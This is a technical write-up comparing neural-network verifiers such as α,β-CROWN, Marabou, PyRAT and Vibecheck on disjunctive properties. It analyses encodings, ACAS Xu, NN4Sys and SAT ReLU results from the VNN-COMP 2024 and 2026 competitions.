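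For nested formulas, the layers have a clear advantage in avoiding code changes, since they worked with two very different unmodified verifiers. DNF also requires no changes if the verifier reads competition files or a script submits the terms one at a time. However, the script cannot make the verifier share work between terms, and adding that ability to a tool that lacks it would mean changing its code.

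### Why α,β-CROWN did better than Marabou

The three-way comparison changes several things at once, so the gap between the two solvers is weak evidence about disjunctions.

The paper names a single CPU machine for the MNIST comparison, so a graphics processor probably does not explain those results. Experiments on the larger datasets used a V100 graphics processor with 32 GB of memory, but Afzal and colleagues moved ImageNet to the CPU machine because many of its instances did not fit.

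The comparisons on smoothness and strong robustness mostly measure how quickly a solver finds counterexamples, and give little evidence of how well it proves that none exist. Almost 99% of the MNIST instances violated smoothness, which limits how far the confidence may move. For strong robustness, which requires the confidence to stay high, every MNIST instance at thresholds above 15% was either violated or trivially safe because the original image's confidence was too low for the property to apply.

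Afzal and colleagues credit part of α,β-CROWN's lead to its gradient-guided attack, but their encoding makes this attack harder. For example, the property might be an "or" of two inequalities, y₁ ≥ y₀ and y₂ ≥ y₀, with an input where y₀ exceeds y₁ by 3 and y₂ by 5. The added neurons compute ReLU(0.0001 − 3) and ReLU(0.0001 − 5), which are both 0 and stay 0 for all nearby inputs. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The larger of y₁ − y₀ and y₂ − y₀ would still have a nonzero gradient there. α,β-CROWN did find counterexamples with the added layers, but possibly from lucky starting points or through the later search.

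The two solvers use different methods to compute bounds and to search, so their performance would differ even with identical layers and a property that has no "or".

Only the two Marabou configurations keep the solver and the machine the same while changing how the property is expressed. Marabou did better with the layers than with direct constraints. This fits its design, since it can apply its layer-by-layer bounds and its DeepSoI search to the added ReLUs but can make little use of an undecided disjunction. The result is evidence against assuming that native support is the best way to handle an "or" in Marabou. It does not show whether splitting would be better still. Testing that would require a third configuration, in which Marabou solves the simplified terms one by one on the same machine, with one time limit for the whole set.

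### ACAS Xu and NN4Sys in the competition

Marabou finished second in the 2023 competition and third of eight tools in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2024 it scored 751 points, against 1,200 for α,β-CROWN and 1,001 for PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. These totals depend heavily on penalties. Brix and colleagues count 403 Marabou answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, only one of them on ACAS Xu.

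The table gives the number of instances solved. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues. NN4Sys is the benchmark that includes the learned indexes.

| Tool | ACAS Xu 2024 (of 186) | ACAS Xu 2026 (of 186) | NN4Sys 2026 (of 194) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 186 | 184 |
| PyRAT | 184 | 186 | 163 |
| nnenum | 185 | 183 | 22 |
| Marabou | 179 | did not enter | did not enter |
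| NNV | 97 | 177 | 31 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 92 | 26 |

Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and some bound propagation but no branch and bound.

In 2024, Marabou ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor. That difference alone does not explain Marabou's result on ACAS Xu, because nnenum and PyRAT solved more instances on the same kind of machine as Marabou. Changes to NNV between 2024 and 2026 let it solve 80 more instances, far more than the gap of seven between Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

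ACAS Xu also contains few disjunctive queries. Properties 1 to 4, which need no splitting, account for 180 of the 186 instances, and properties 5 to 10 appear once each. A tool that failed on all six would lose only 3.2 of the benchmark's 100 points.

Ladner and colleagues list the running time for every instance but do not label the properties. The last six instances are probably properties 5 to 10 in order, because the two sat answers would then be for properties 7 and 8, which MathWorks also found violated.

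| Property | Queries if split | Answer | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | unsat | 5.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 8 | unsat | 8.4 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | 2 | sat | 1.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | 3 | sat | 1.3 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | unsat | 4.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 4 | unsat | 4.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

None of these was difficult for the two tools with a limit of 116 seconds. Weaker tools had more trouble, and eight of the 13 entrants failed to solve property 6 and seven failed to find the counterexample to property 7. But the slowest ACAS Xu times for Vibecheck and PyRAT, 18.1 and 25.4 seconds, were both on instances of property 2, which is a single conjunctive query. The size of the input box and the behaviour of the particular network seem to matter more than the number of disjuncts.

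The same list contains a possible example of an encoding error. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, received three penalties on ACAS Xu, for properties 5, 9 and 10. These are the three properties whose negation is an "or" of four single inequalities on one input box. Ladner and colleagues do not give a cause, but mishandling the "or" would produce this pattern.

The learned-index files in NN4Sys contain much longer disjunctions, and the tools' results also differ more on that benchmark. NeuralSAT, the 2026 entrant closest to Marabou in design, solved 183 instances on ACAS Xu but only 121 on NN4Sys. However, the published NN4Sys totals also include networks that estimate the size of database results and networks that choose video quality, so a tool may have lost points on the long disjunctions, on the larger networks or on an operation it did not support. The α,β-CROWN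 team also helped to design the benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage.

### Disjunctions inside the network

The hardest disjunctions at VNN-COMP 2026 were probably in the networks of the SAT ReLU benchmark, not in the specification files. The benchmark encodes random logical formulas as networks, using ReLU constructions like those in the NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues. The output condition is only a conjunction of two inequalities. Each formula is an "and" of clauses, and each clause is an "or" of three alternatives. The largest formulas can have 100 variables and 500 clauses. Expanding 500 such clauses into an "or" of "and"s would give 3⁵⁰⁰ terms, or about 10²³⁸, so mechanical splitting is impossible.

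The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved all 100. Bound propagation with branch and bound can therefore handle some very large combinations of "and" and "or" encoded with ReLUs, although random formulas vary greatly in difficulty and many may be easy. PyRAT and NNV also solved all the satisfiable formulas, but PyRAT solved 39 of the unsatisfiable ones and NNV solved none. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, a solver has to rule out every combination of alternatives.
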